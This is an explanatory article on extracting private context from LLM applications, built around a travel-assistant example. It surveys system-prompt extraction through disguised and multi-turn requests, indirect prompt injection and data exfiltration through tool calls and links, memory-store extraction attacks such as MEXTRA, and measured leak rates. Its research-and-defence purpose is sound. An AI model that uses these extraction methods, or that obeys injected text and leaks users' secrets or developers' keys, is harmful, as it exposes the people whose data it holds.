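# Extraction of private context from LLM applications through prompts and tools

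## What private context does an LLM application hold, and who might extract it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Companies use LLMs to build applications such as customer-service chatbots, email assistants and programming tools. When a person sends a message, the application adds other text before running the model, such as the developer's instructions, earlier conversations, notes about the user, documents and search results. Some of this text is confidential. Extraction means obtaining that confidential text without the right to it, either by querying the model directly or through the tools the model calls.

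The context window is all the text a model reads before it produces its next output. Private context is material in the context window, or retrievable into it, that should stay hidden from the person who queries the model or receives its output. Whether text is private therefore depends on who that person is. For example, a user's old chats should be hidden from every other customer but not from that user, while the developer's instructions are normally secret from all customers.

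### A travel assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guide for AI agents (assistants that take actions as well as answer questions), describes a public-facing travel assistant. The assistant searches the web for current information about destinations and has access to the user's private details so that it can make bookings. Suppose a travel company runs a similar assistant without the safeguards in Meta's example.

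The assistant has a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, comes before the user's messages and is normally hidden from the user. This one sets the tone, lists the tools and includes a commercial rule that lets the assistant offer up to 15 per cent off to a customer who is about to book elsewhere. The developer has also pasted in an API key, which works like a password between programs. Anyone who presents this key to the hotel-booking service can make reservations at the company's expense. The key is 32 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a separate entry for system prompt leakage.

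The assistant also has a long-term memory, which stores records about each user across sessions. The application retrieves the records that seem relevant. One customer, Ana, mentioned in the spring that she has diabetes and needs a refrigerator in her room for insulin. In another chat, she said which two weeks in August her flat will be empty. These secrets vary greatly in size, from the long, random key to the yes-or-no fact of whether Ana has diabetes. Shannon entropy, the average uncertainty about a value, measures both in bits.

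### From a request to a single sequence of text

Ana now asks for a hotel in Lisbon in October. The application adds her question to a list of messages as a user message, after the system prompt and the earlier messages of the session. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, gives each message a role, which identifies the source of the text (OpenAI, the application's developer, the user, the model or a tool), and a content field, which holds the text (OpenAI, 2025). If a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, so the user may not know how much of it the model still receives.

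Before the model runs, the application searches Ana's long-term memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, describe the usual method. Software turns the new input and every stored record into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. The application then takes the *k* records nearest to the input. In symbols, for an input *x* and a store *D*,

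R(x) = { d ∈ D : dist(e(x), e(d)) is among the k smallest }

where e(x) is the embedding of *x*, and the developer chooses *k*. Ana's question concerns hotels, so the record about the refrigerator comes back, although she has not mentioned it today. According to Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT's memory feature and the memory service Mem0 both retrieve records automatically in this way, without showing the user a separate step.

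The application then joins everything into one sequence. OpenAI's documentation for its gpt-oss models shows a complete request about the weather in San Francisco as a single string. It begins with a message that gives the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort. The developer's instructions and a definition of each tool follow, then the user's question, the model's reasoning, a call to the weather tool with the city as its parameter, and the tool's output. The string ends with a marker that opens the model's next turn. Formats vary between models, but the special markers that separate messages are also part of the sequence. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

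The model has to run at least twice to answer Ana's question. On the first pass, it outputs a call to the web-search tool. The application runs the search, appends the result and runs the model again on the longer string. Gao and colleagues report that common agent frameworks stop this loop after 5 to 20 tool calls per user query. In the design they describe, memory retrieval runs again on every pass, and from the second pass onwards the input *x* is the tool's response. The text of a hotel's web page can therefore affect which of Ana's records enter the context window.

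By the time the assistant answers, the string contains the discount rule, the API key, the insulin record and several paragraphs from third-party hotel websites. Ana sees only her own messages, the reply and perhaps some of the tool calls and results. The Model Spec says that users may be unaware of the hidden instructions, and that developers may be unaware of messages OpenAI has inserted.

### Why the model has no access control of its own

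A conventional database can check each request against the requester's permissions, but an LLM has no such step. It computes each token from the text before it, so any passage in that text can shape the output or reappear in it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Nobody can give the same assurance for a prompt, because an LLM only predicts the next token and has no separate category for data.

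Applications usually rely on role labels instead. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that roles carry privilege: the system prompt outranks the user's message, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect that document. The ranking also determines only which of two conflicting instructions should win, so the model can still access every passage in its context. The travel company can add an instruction to keep the API key confidential, but that instruction is in the same string as the key.

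Reliable access control has to be outside the model, in the code that controls what enters the context window and what happens to the output. If an application never loads other customers' records into a user's session, it cannot reveal them to that user, whatever the user types.

### Three pairs of owner and attacker

Attackers reach private context through two channels. In the prompt channel, an attacker sends messages to the model and reads its replies. In the tool channel, data enters through a tool's results, or leaves through a tool call's parameters, a link or a loaded image.

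The first attacker is a competitor who opens an account with the travel company to get the discount rule and the key. The developer owns this data, the competitor is an ordinary user, and everything passes through the prompt channel. He has black-box access, meaning he can send queries and read text replies but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its probabilities or any hidden text. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker with this access who can send any valid query at any time, mix attempts with innocent requests, and reword each attempt based on the last reply, even a refusal. He may recover the system prompt verbatim, nearly verbatim or in paraphrase, and may piece it together from several replies.

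A customer may instead want what Ana told the assistant. Ana owns this data, and the attacker again has an account, black-box access and the prompt channel. Unlike the competitor's query, his must first make the application retrieve Ana's records into his session so that the model can repeat them. This is possible where customers share one store. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 bind each user's memory to a unique identifier, and argue that a malicious user can therefore retrieve only his own records. Their argument holds for memories where the application checks the identifier correctly. It does not cover applications that omit the check, or confidential document collections that an application searches on behalf of every customer. *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy risks by Du, Li and colleagues (2025), lists several kinds of attack on such collections,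 all using black-box access.

An outsider who wants Ana's data doesn't need an account with the travel company. He cannot send messages in her session or read the replies, so he relies on the tool channel both to reach the assistant and to get the data out. One way in is planted content, such as a web page that the assistant will find when it searches for hotels. The Model Spec gives an example of how data can get out. A user asks about a tax credit and supplies an income and a social security number. The model finds a page that recommends visiting a web address with both values filled in. If the model opens that address, the request sends both values to whoever runs the site. This transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

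The outsider can also attack through a malicious tool. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who offers a tool through a public marketplace, waits for agents to adopt it, and then changes its behaviour on his own server, which requires no change on the agent's side. He needs no separate collection point, because the parameters of each call already go to his server. But someone who controls a weather tool can attack only when a user's request leads the agent to call it, and the framework's limit on tool calls caps what he can collect each time. Personal data also travels in parameters during normal use. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a request for a medical appointment passes on a health condition from memory. A search for Ana's hotel may legitimately mention a refrigerator for insulin, and a defender who looks only at the parameters will have trouble telling that call from a theft.

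### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which low-authority text gains the authority of a more privileged source. David C traces the term to 2022 and attributes the flaw to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content, then treat the model's response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model directly. The competitor would do this by wording a message so that the model treats it as an instruction from the travel company. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it. Meta describes a case closer to extraction, in which a spam message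 instructs an email assistant to collect the inbox's contents and send them to the spammer.

The spammer has no permission to read the inbox or send mail from the account, but the assistant can do both and does so on the spammer's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, and they can usually fix the flaw. But David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable", which would mean that designers can reduce the risk but should not expect to remove it.

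Banning models from following any instructions in tool results would also stop useful work. The Model Spec gives such text no authority by default but lets users delegate some to it. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's own files. The model then has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to exploit that judgement.

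An attacker may be able to extract private context with a simple question, without injection. Some disclosures involve no attacker. Du and colleagues mention an assistant that drafts an email to a man's current manager and reveals that he is talking to other employers.

### Neighbouring attacks, and what counts as success

Jailbreaking means trying to get past a model's behavioural or safety restrictions, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. Extraction aims to obtain particular hidden text. Attackers can use similar techniques for both, but Nayan and colleagues point out that success at one does not establish success at the other.

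Recovery of training data is a different attack because the secret is in the model itself. Models memorise parts of their training text, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct those parts by querying the model. The travel company's key and Ana's records have never been in the training data. The key is in a prompt and the records are in a database, so the company can change the key or delete the records without altering the model. The literature does not always make this distinction. Du and colleagues discuss the theft of documents from a searchable collection under the heading of training-data extraction, although the documents reach the model through the context window.

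Someone observing the network can also expose Ana's conversation with the assistant. The observer cannot read the encrypted packets, but can record their size and timing, infer the lengths of the tokens, and use the regularity of language to reconstruct text. Du and colleagues class this as a side-channel attack, together with attacks that time a server's responses to find out whether it has recently processed a similar prompt. Neither kind of attacker obtains the secret from the wording of a reply or the contents of a tool call.

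Many studies of extraction report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's criterion for a leak, but the criteria vary widely. In a test of agents with command-line access, Ye and colleagues count a success when the agent uploads a file of secrets to a remote server. Nayan and colleagues compare the model's replies with the protected prompt and score exact copies separately from partial matches. Gao and colleagues report the proportion of a victim's memory records that the attacker recovers, rather than a rate per attempt. Equal percentages can therefore represent very different losses. For example, a paraphrase of the travel company's discount rule fails a test for exact copying even though it gives the competitor everything he wanted. Half of the API key scores well on partial overlap but can't be used to book rooms.

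## How are system prompts extracted through conversation, and how often does it work?

The competitor who wants the travel company's discount rule can only send prompts, so he has to find wording that is likely to make the model reply with a copy of its system prompt. People first did this by hand, and researchers have since built software to do it.

### Plain and disguised requests

The simplest attack is to ask the model for its system prompt. Some system prompts have no instruction to keep them secret, and a model trained to be helpful will then often reveal them. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) requested the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it complied at once. Its subagents, which handle narrower jobs such as planning, refused at first, but revealed their prompts after the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction techniques on them.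 The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

If a model refuses, the attacker can request a task that involves copying the instructions, such as translating them, turning them into a data file, encoding them or using them to complete a half-written document. Zheng and colleagues attribute the success of these disguised requests to a mismatch in training, an idea from Wei and colleagues (2023). Developers train a model to refuse requests in the forms they expect, but the model can translate and reformat text in many other forms. It may therefore carry out a request in one language that it would refuse in another. A filter that searches replies for the original wording will also miss a translation.

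Other attackers ask for the system prompt openly and give the model a reason to reveal it. They claim to be auditors, mention a deadline or offer something in return. The model is trained both to be helpful and to protect confidential information. These requests bring the two aims into conflict, and sometimes the model reveals the prompt.

Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested requests for the system prompt that were placed between harmless questions, broken into reasoning steps, or accompanied by examples of the desired output. They counted an attempt as successful when the embeddings of the reply and the true prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. With no defence in place, placing the request between harmless questions succeeded on 87 to 99 per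 cent of the prompts they gave GPT-4, depending on the dataset. For GPT-4.1, the rates ranged from 29 to 80 per cent across all methods and datasets. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so these figures describe older models.

### Pressure over several turns

An attacker can keep asking after the model refuses. Earlier messages and replies stay in the context window, where they affect later answers. The attacker might first ask which topics the assistant covers, then how its instructions are organised, and finally how they are worded. Nayan and colleagues point out that no single query in such a series has to look suspicious. Each partial answer also makes a fuller one more likely, because a model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it.

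In 2024, Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues raised the average attack success rate from 17.7 per cent to 86.2 per cent over several turns by exploiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who pushes back. Those rates are for 2024 models, but Zheng and colleagues report that a multi-turn attack also worked on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model released in January 2026. Single questions failed, but an 11-turn series of gradually larger requests succeeded.

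### Software that writes the queries

An attacker with black-box access cannot see how a small change to a query alters the probabilities inside the target model. PLeak (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) works around this by developing the query on a substitute, an open model whose weights the attacker can see. The attacker gives the substitute known system prompts and computes gradients, which show how changes to the query would affect the probability that the model repeats its prompt. The attacker uses these gradients to improve the query, and sends it to the real target once it works well on the substitute. The attack succeeds if the query transfers, meaning that the two models respond similarly to it.

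Das and colleagues quote the PLeak paper's results on a set of role descriptions for chatbots, where PLeak extracted exact copies of 59.5 per cent of the prompts from a Falcon model and 72.8 per cent from a Llama model. Perez and Ribeiro's handwritten attacks from 2022 extracted 2.4 and 14.6 per cent respectively. PLeak transfers less reliably to later commercial models. Zheng and colleagues gave it three attempts at a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, and its best attempt had a similarity to the true text of 0.77 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.45 on GPT-4o.

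LeakAgent, by Nie and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning to train an LLM to write extraction queries. The LLM sends a query to the target, and a program scores the reply by how much of the secret it discloses. The LLM is then trained to write more queries like those that scored well. The method needs no access to the target beyond its replies, but the trainer must know the secrets used for practice. According to Zheng and colleagues, LeakAgent was trained on only 87 harmless prompts and did not account for defences, so its queries may work best against unprotected applications.

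Zheng and colleagues' own system, JustAsk, trains no model. It uses a programming agent that chooses from a fixed list of 28 techniques, half of them for single messages and half for conversations. The agent ranks each technique *s* by a formula from the mathematics of gambling machines:

UCB(s) = r(s) + c √(ln N / n(s))

Here r(s) is the technique's success rate so far, n(s) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts. The constant *c*, set to √2, controls how much the agent favours techniques it has rarely tried. Suppose that after 12 attempts, one technique has worked in 6 of 10 tries and another in 1 of 2. The first scores 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and the second scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the agent tries the second next.

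This choice helped only when the agent had enough attempts. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, JustAsk reached a similarity of 0.76 to the true prompt within three attempts, 0.87 within five and 0.89 within ten. When the same agent used no techniques and made a plain request, it scored 0.80 in each case, so JustAsk's advantage was at most 0.09.

### A test of 1,200 commercial applications

Laboratory tests use prompts that researchers wrote or collected. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 1,200 real applications to find out how often they leak (*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, June 2026). They took 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. Most applications on the GPT Store and Poe consist mainly of a system prompt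 on top of a model, while the other four platforms support agents with tools and workflows. Within each platform, the researchers chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category.

The researchers collected extraction queries from open security communities, where any user could find them. Their software sent each query to each application ten times, because a model selects its tokens partly at random and may reveal something in one attempt that it refused to reveal in another. The software saved every exchange for manual checking.

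The researchers had no copy of the hidden prompts. Where a developer had published contact details, they asked whether the recovered text was genuine. Otherwise they required a suspected leak to appear with the same meaning in at least seven of the ten replies to one query. Two researchers then read the logs independently, and the case counted only if both judged it a leak. They published the results without saying which platform was which:

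| Platform | Applications that leaked, of 200 | Leak rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

In all, 1,064 applications (88.7 per cent) leaked content, which ranged from ordinary task rules to private API keys. Two of the six vendors rated the problem as medium severity.

These percentages are the share of applications that leaked in response to at least one query, so they do not measure the chance that a single attempt will work. They also do not estimate the rate across all the applications on a platform, because the researchers chose the 200 for coverage and gave every platform equal weight. The gap between platforms D and F is too large to be explained by chance in samples of this size, but it could come from the underlying models, the platforms' own protections or the kinds of prompt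 that developers write there.

The result fits earlier work. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues of 14,904 custom GPTs, the applications that users build on ChatGPT. The study found that 92.2 per cent were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

The rule of seven in ten undercounts the applications that leak in one respect. If an application leaks its prompt half the time it receives a certain query, it has only a 17 per cent chance of leaking seven or more times in ten, so that query would probably not identify it. An attacker who sent the query ten times would almost certainly get the prompt at least once, but might not know which reply was genuine. The researchers had the same difficulty.

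### Is the recovered text the real prompt?

A model asked for its instructions may also confabulate, presenting a plausible but invented set as real. Repeating the query exposes inventions that change from one reply to the next, but not those that stay the same. The travel assistant might state ten times out of ten that it must be polite, give accurate prices and avoid legal advice, because those are likely rules for a travel assistant, even if the company never wrote them.

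Consistent results can be a misleading sign that extraction worked, as experiments by Zheng and colleagues show. They queried 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They scored consistency by averaging the similarity between repeated uses of one technique and the similarity between the results of different techniques. All 41 models passed the threshold of 0.7, which the researchers describe as a 100 per cent success rate, but only 19 passed at 0.85. The researchers classified 68 per cent of the recovered prompts as containing little more than the model's identity and general principles such as helpfulness and honesty. Only Grok, xAI's model, supplied actual prompt text with its markup.

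Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never gave the right one in repeated tests. A company is unlikely to write a competitor's name into its own model's instructions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contains the output of other companies' models. If so, the models were repeating what they had learned in training, and could give a false answer as consistently as a true one.

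There is also evidence that consistency indicates accuracy. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the text that Zheng and colleagues recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. For a Claude Code subagent, the recovered text scored 0.94 against a prompt that others had taken from the program's code. In conversations where the researchers knew the true prompt, consistency and similarity to the truth correlated at 0.94. But those conversations all had a prompt to recover, so the correlation doesn't show how a model behaves when it has no such prompt, or has one and invents another. Zheng and colleagues accept that their score measures agreement, not accuracy.

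Yang and colleagues had stronger evidence, because they tested applications that developers had built around a system prompt, and human readers could distinguish a detailed workflow from general remarks about helpfulness. However, their rule compared ten replies to the same query, and an invented prompt is more likely to stay consistent across those than across replies to different queries. They wrote to only 368 developers, so most of the 1,064 cases probably rest on consistency and the reviewers' judgement. At least some of the leaks were certainly real. After one warning, the developer of a travel-planning application revoked an API key that had appeared in the recovered text, which would have been pointless if the model had invented the key. The 88.7 per cent figure is good evidence that most of these applications disclose the substance of their instructions, but weaker evidence that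 each recovered prompt is complete or word for word.

The surest way to rule out confabulation is to plant a secret that no model could guess. Serpa and colleagues put a random string of 16 letters and digits into a system prompt and told the model never to reveal it in any form, including translation. Counting upper and lower case letters separately, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ such strings, so if the exact string appears in a reply, it must have come from the context window.

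The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and directed by a human researcher. The software removed the secret string from everything the agent read, so the agent could not reveal it in its own messages. The agent obtained the string from 296 of the 363 text models in OpenRouter's catalogue, or 81.5 per cent. It had not obtained the string from another 50 when the study ended, and the researchers discarded the remaining 17. It also obtained the string from four models released after the researchers had fixed the list. Of these 300 successes, 170 involved a switch to a language other than English, most often French.

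Those language counts record which technique succeeded first with each model. They do not show that French works better than other languages, because the agent and its supervisor chose what to try and in what order. A single success was enough to count a model, however many attempts had failed before it. The prompt did not present the string as a password or an API key, so a model might protect a real credential more or less carefully.

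### Attention drift

Many of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions to keep them secret. To find out why models ignore such instructions, Yang and colleagues examined attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. Measuring attention requires access to a model's internal values, so they used three open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They ran 200,000 tests on each model by combining 10 system prompts, 200 extraction queries and 100 defensive instructions. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the true prompts, recording a success only when a reply explicitly revealed the prompt and a failure only when the model clearly refused.

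They summarised each test by the defence attention ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the output tokens to each token of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the same average for the attacker's query. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention, while a ratio near 0 means that nearly all of it goes to the query. The researchers took these values from the model's last layer and also calculated the ratio for the first output token alone, to see how attention was divided when the reply began.

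Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones in all three models, even at the first token. Yang and colleagues call this shift from the defensive instruction towards the query "attention drift". They looked for its origin by comparing the two groups of tokens at four stages of the calculation. At each stage they computed

Δ = (X_adv − X_def) / (X_adv + X_def)

where X is the average size of the quantity at that stage. A positive value favours the attacker's tokens.

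1. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called a hidden state, *h*. Here Δ was close to zero, so neither group had an advantage.
2. It multiplies *h* by a matrix of weights to produce a key, *k*. The attacker's tokens now had a very small advantage.
3. It compares each key with a vector *q*, which represents what the model is looking for as it writes the next token. The result is a score, q·k / √d, where *d* is the length of the key. A clear gap appeared at this stage. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that *q* reflects the model's effort to answer the latest message, so the words of that message match it best.
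4. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The gap widened sharply.

Softmax widens gaps because it is exponential. A token whose score is 3 points higher than another's receives about 20 times as much attention. Most tokens in the experiment had negative scores, and Yang and colleagues argue that softmax reduces their share to almost nothing, leaving a small group with scores of zero or above to divide the attention. In Llama-2, 1.54 per cent of the attacker's tokens belonged to this group, against 1.39 per cent of the defensive ones, and their mean scores were 0.335 and 0.242. For the total attention on each set of tokens, P, the researchers derive this approximation:

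P_adv / P_def ≈ e^(μ_adv − μ_def) × (n_adv ρ_adv) / (n_def ρ_def)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the set, ρ is the share with scores of zero or above, and μ is the mean of those scores.

The formula predicts a smaller effect than the word "exponential" suggests. If the attacker's query and the defensive instruction are equally long, the Llama-2 figures give the query only about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction, a defence attention ratio of 0.45. For Mistral, the factor is about 1.6 and the ratio is 0.38. A steeper rise at the last stage would probably require a few tokens with scores far above the mean, which these averages would not show. The approximation also omits tokens with negative scores. In Llama-2 these outnumber the others by more than 60 to 1, so their combined effect is negligible only if their scores are well below zero.

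Yang and colleagues call attention drift the "root cause" of leaks in one place and say in another that leaks correlate with it. Their measurements support only the correlation, because they compare successful attacks with failed ones, and something else may produce both the leak and the low ratio. For example, earlier layers may determine whether the model will refuse, and a model that is about to refuse might then attend, in its last layer, to the instruction telling it to refuse.

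A causal test would change only the attention. The closest test is AREA, a defence in which the same researchers trained a few extra input vectors to draw attention back to the defensive instruction. AREA reduced leaks, and it worked less well when they left the attention objective out of the training. This is some evidence that attention plays a causal role, but the vectors could also have changed other parts of the model's calculation, and most of the training objectives did not concern attention.

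The choice of models also limits how far the result applies to the commercial platforms. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the other two from 2024, and all three have only seven or eight billion parameters. Commercial LLMs use attention too, so attention drift could also occur in them. But developers have since trained models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message, which may change where attention goes. Nobody outside the companies can measure attention in a closed model. Attention drift is therefore a plausible explanation for the 1,064 leaks, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on the applications that leaked.

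The attention drift explanation is also compatible with Ye and colleagues' account of prompt injection as role confusion, because a model could make both mistakes in the same reply. Role confusion is an error in identifying the source of a text, while attention drift concerns how much weight the model then gives that text.

### Frontier models and agents in 2026

Zheng and colleagues also tested four leading models using known system prompts. Without a defence, the similarity between the recovered text and the true prompt was 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 0.78 for GPT-5.2, 0.70 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average only from 0.72 to 0.68. All four scores are below the 0.9 threshold that Das and colleagues used for a successful extraction, which suggests that the models disclosed their prompts partially or in paraphrase.

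By contrast, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight frontier models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused all 160 direct requests for a secret. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Fairoze and colleagues told the models to protect a particular number and then asked for it openly, whereas JustAsk adapts its approach over as many as 20 attempts and is credited for text that only resembles the prompt. A number is also easier to withhold than the general sense of a model's instructions, because the instructions affect every ordinary answer.

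Serpa and colleagues combined a precise secret with an adaptive attacker, and most models revealed it. Their figure of 81.5 per cent covers a whole catalogue, including cheap models and ones hobbyists have adapted for role play, so it should not be read as a rate for frontier models. In the tests of 41 models, Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns for the 12 closed commercial models, 2.4 for the 23 open ones and 1.3 for the six community adaptations, although these counts depend on their consistency score.

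Agents present attackers with further obstacles. For *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An existing attack recovered less as complexity rose. It did even worse when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed the attacker only the final answer, as many products do. Length, structure and defensive text all varied between the levels, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

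Li and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions. It starts from a template of a system prompt's usual sections and recovers them one at a time, using what it has already obtained to write the next request. It stops or restarts when further queries bring little new information. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the recovered prompts were on average 12.5 per cent closer to the originals than those from earlier attacks. The gain was 12.2 per cent on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, where the attacker may see only the agent's actions.

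## How can past conversations and stored memories be recovered by querying the model?

The system prompt is usually the same for every customer, but other parts of the context window can hold one person's data, such as earlier messages or records from long-term memory. An attacker can ask the model for this data much as he would ask for the system prompt. But he first needs a context window that contains someone else's data, and the studies differ in how they assume he gets one.

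### The Conversation Reconstruction Attack

*Reconstruct Your Previous Conversations!* (Chu, Sha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would repeat a user's conversation to somebody else. Its Conversation Reconstruction Attack assumes that the attacker can send messages in a session that already contains a victim's chat. The attacker has black-box access and cannot see the chat history on screen, but the model receives that history again with each new message.

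The researchers simulated the victim through OpenAI's API. They sent texts from public datasets, including medical questions, program code and story prompts, as the victim's messages, usually four to a conversation. They then sent the attacker's request and compared the reply with the victim's messages. They ran 100 conversations for each setting on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The replies were scored on edit similarity and semantic similarity. Edit similarity depends on how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, so exact copies score highest. Semantic similarity compares embeddings, so a close paraphrase also scores well. To find out what the semantic scores meant, two people labelled 120 replies by hand. Replies below 0.20 were often refusals, those between 0.50 and 0.80 contained part of the conversation, and those above 0.80 were close to copies.

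When the attacker simply asked for the earlier chat, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.79 for semantic similarity and 0.76 for edit similarity, while GPT-4 averaged 0.25 on both. Many refusals and a few near-copies would give GPT-4's average, so it doesn't show that a quarter of each conversation leaked.

How much the models revealed depended on the content. GPT-3.5 scored 0.91 for creative writing and 0.67 for translation, while GPT-4 scored 0.46 and 0.10. In a separate test with random strings, both models repeated plain digits more accurately than mixtures of letters, digits and symbols. Chu and colleagues suggest this may have been because the mixtures looked more like secret keys. GPT-4 also revealed less of long conversations, with semantic similarity 65 per cent lower after eight rounds than after one.

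Two advanced variants were designed to avoid the refusals. In the UNR ("no restrictions") attack, the attacker claims that anyone may use the earlier messages freely, then asks for them. This had little effect on GPT-4, whose semantic similarity score stayed at or below 0.40 on most tasks. In the PBU ("pretending to be a benign user") attack, the attacker requests an ordinary new task that involves the earlier messages, such as reformatting them. This raised GPT-4's score to about 0.70 on every type of task. Five other models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, scored between 0.76 and 0.83.

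The defences worked mainly against the plain request. The researchers added a note marking the conversation as private, examples of the model declining to repeat a chat, or both. On requests for recommendations, these lowered GPT-3.5's semantic similarity by 0.27, 0.50 and 0.51 respectively. Against the PBU attack, the privacy note lowered GPT-4's score by at most 0.18, and the examples slightly raised it on translation tasks. The researchers also tried rewording the victim's messages before the model received them. At the strongest setting, this roughly halved GPT-4's edit similarity under the PBU attack, from 0.73 to 0.37, but lowered semantic similarity only from 0.78 to 0.59, so the attacker still recovered much of the meaning without the exact words.

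Chu and colleagues argue that the PBU attack is hard to stop because a model can't verify that the person asking it to reuse earlier messages also wrote them. Users constantly ask a model to shorten, translate or reuse what they wrote earlier, so a ban on reusing messages would make long conversations useless.

### How realistic is the access?

The paper describes two ways to access a session that contains someone else's chat. The first is through a custom GPT whose builder has included past conversations as source material. The researchers used the PBU attack on a public one, IELTS Writing Mentor, and it began to reveal writing samples. This access is realistic because anyone can open a public custom GPT. But the builder chose to include the text, so the case is closer to system prompt extraction than to stealing a stranger's chat.

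The second way is to hijack a session, which Chu and colleagues also demonstrated. The victim uses a malicious browser that alters the messages sent to ChatGPT and reads the replies. The attacker can already read everything the victim types while the browser is spying, so the only new information he can get from querying the model is from earlier messages, such as those the victim sent from a safe browser. He could probably also use the victim's login to open the chat history directly, without querying the model.

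The 2024 results are therefore good evidence that models at the time did not reliably withhold earlier messages, but they show little about how often a stranger could have reached those messages.

### Extraction from a shared memory

An attacker doesn't need to enter Ana's session if the travel company keeps every customer's records in one store. Because the application retrieves records by their similarity to the incoming message, one message can both select hers and tell the model to repeat them. Gao and colleagues write this as

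query = anchor ⊕ command

where ⊕ means that the attacker joins the two pieces of text. The anchor is a word or phrase close in meaning to the records he wants. A mention of diabetes, for instance, would tend to retrieve Ana's note about insulin. The command asks the model to disclose whatever the application has retrieved.

MEXTRA, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to the memory of agents. Its prompts contain a locator, which asks for the stored records, and an aligner, which fits the request to the agent's usual form of output. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that MEXTRA reached a complete extraction rate of 87 per cent on an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. This rate is the share of prompts that drew out every record retrieved for them, so it does not measure how much of the whole store the attacker obtained.

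How much of the store the attacker obtains depends on the anchors. Suppose the store has 200 records and the application retrieves four for each query. The attacker needs at least 50 queries to see every record, and 50 are enough only if no record comes back twice. If each query returned four records at random, 50 queries would recover about 64 per cent of the store, because many of the records returned would be repeats.

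Gao and colleagues compare three ways of choosing anchors. MEXTRA asks an LLM for a varied list of phrases in advance and doesn't use the results of earlier queries. RAG-Thief, from 2024, uses a small model to generate text that might come before and after each recovered passage, and this text supplies the next anchors. IKEA, from 2025, picks out important concepts from earlier replies and varies them. It keeps new anchors close enough to the store's subject matter to retrieve something, but far enough from previous ones to avoid repeats. *ADAM*, a 2026 paper on another attack that adapts its queries, describes the success rates of earlier attacks as often low.

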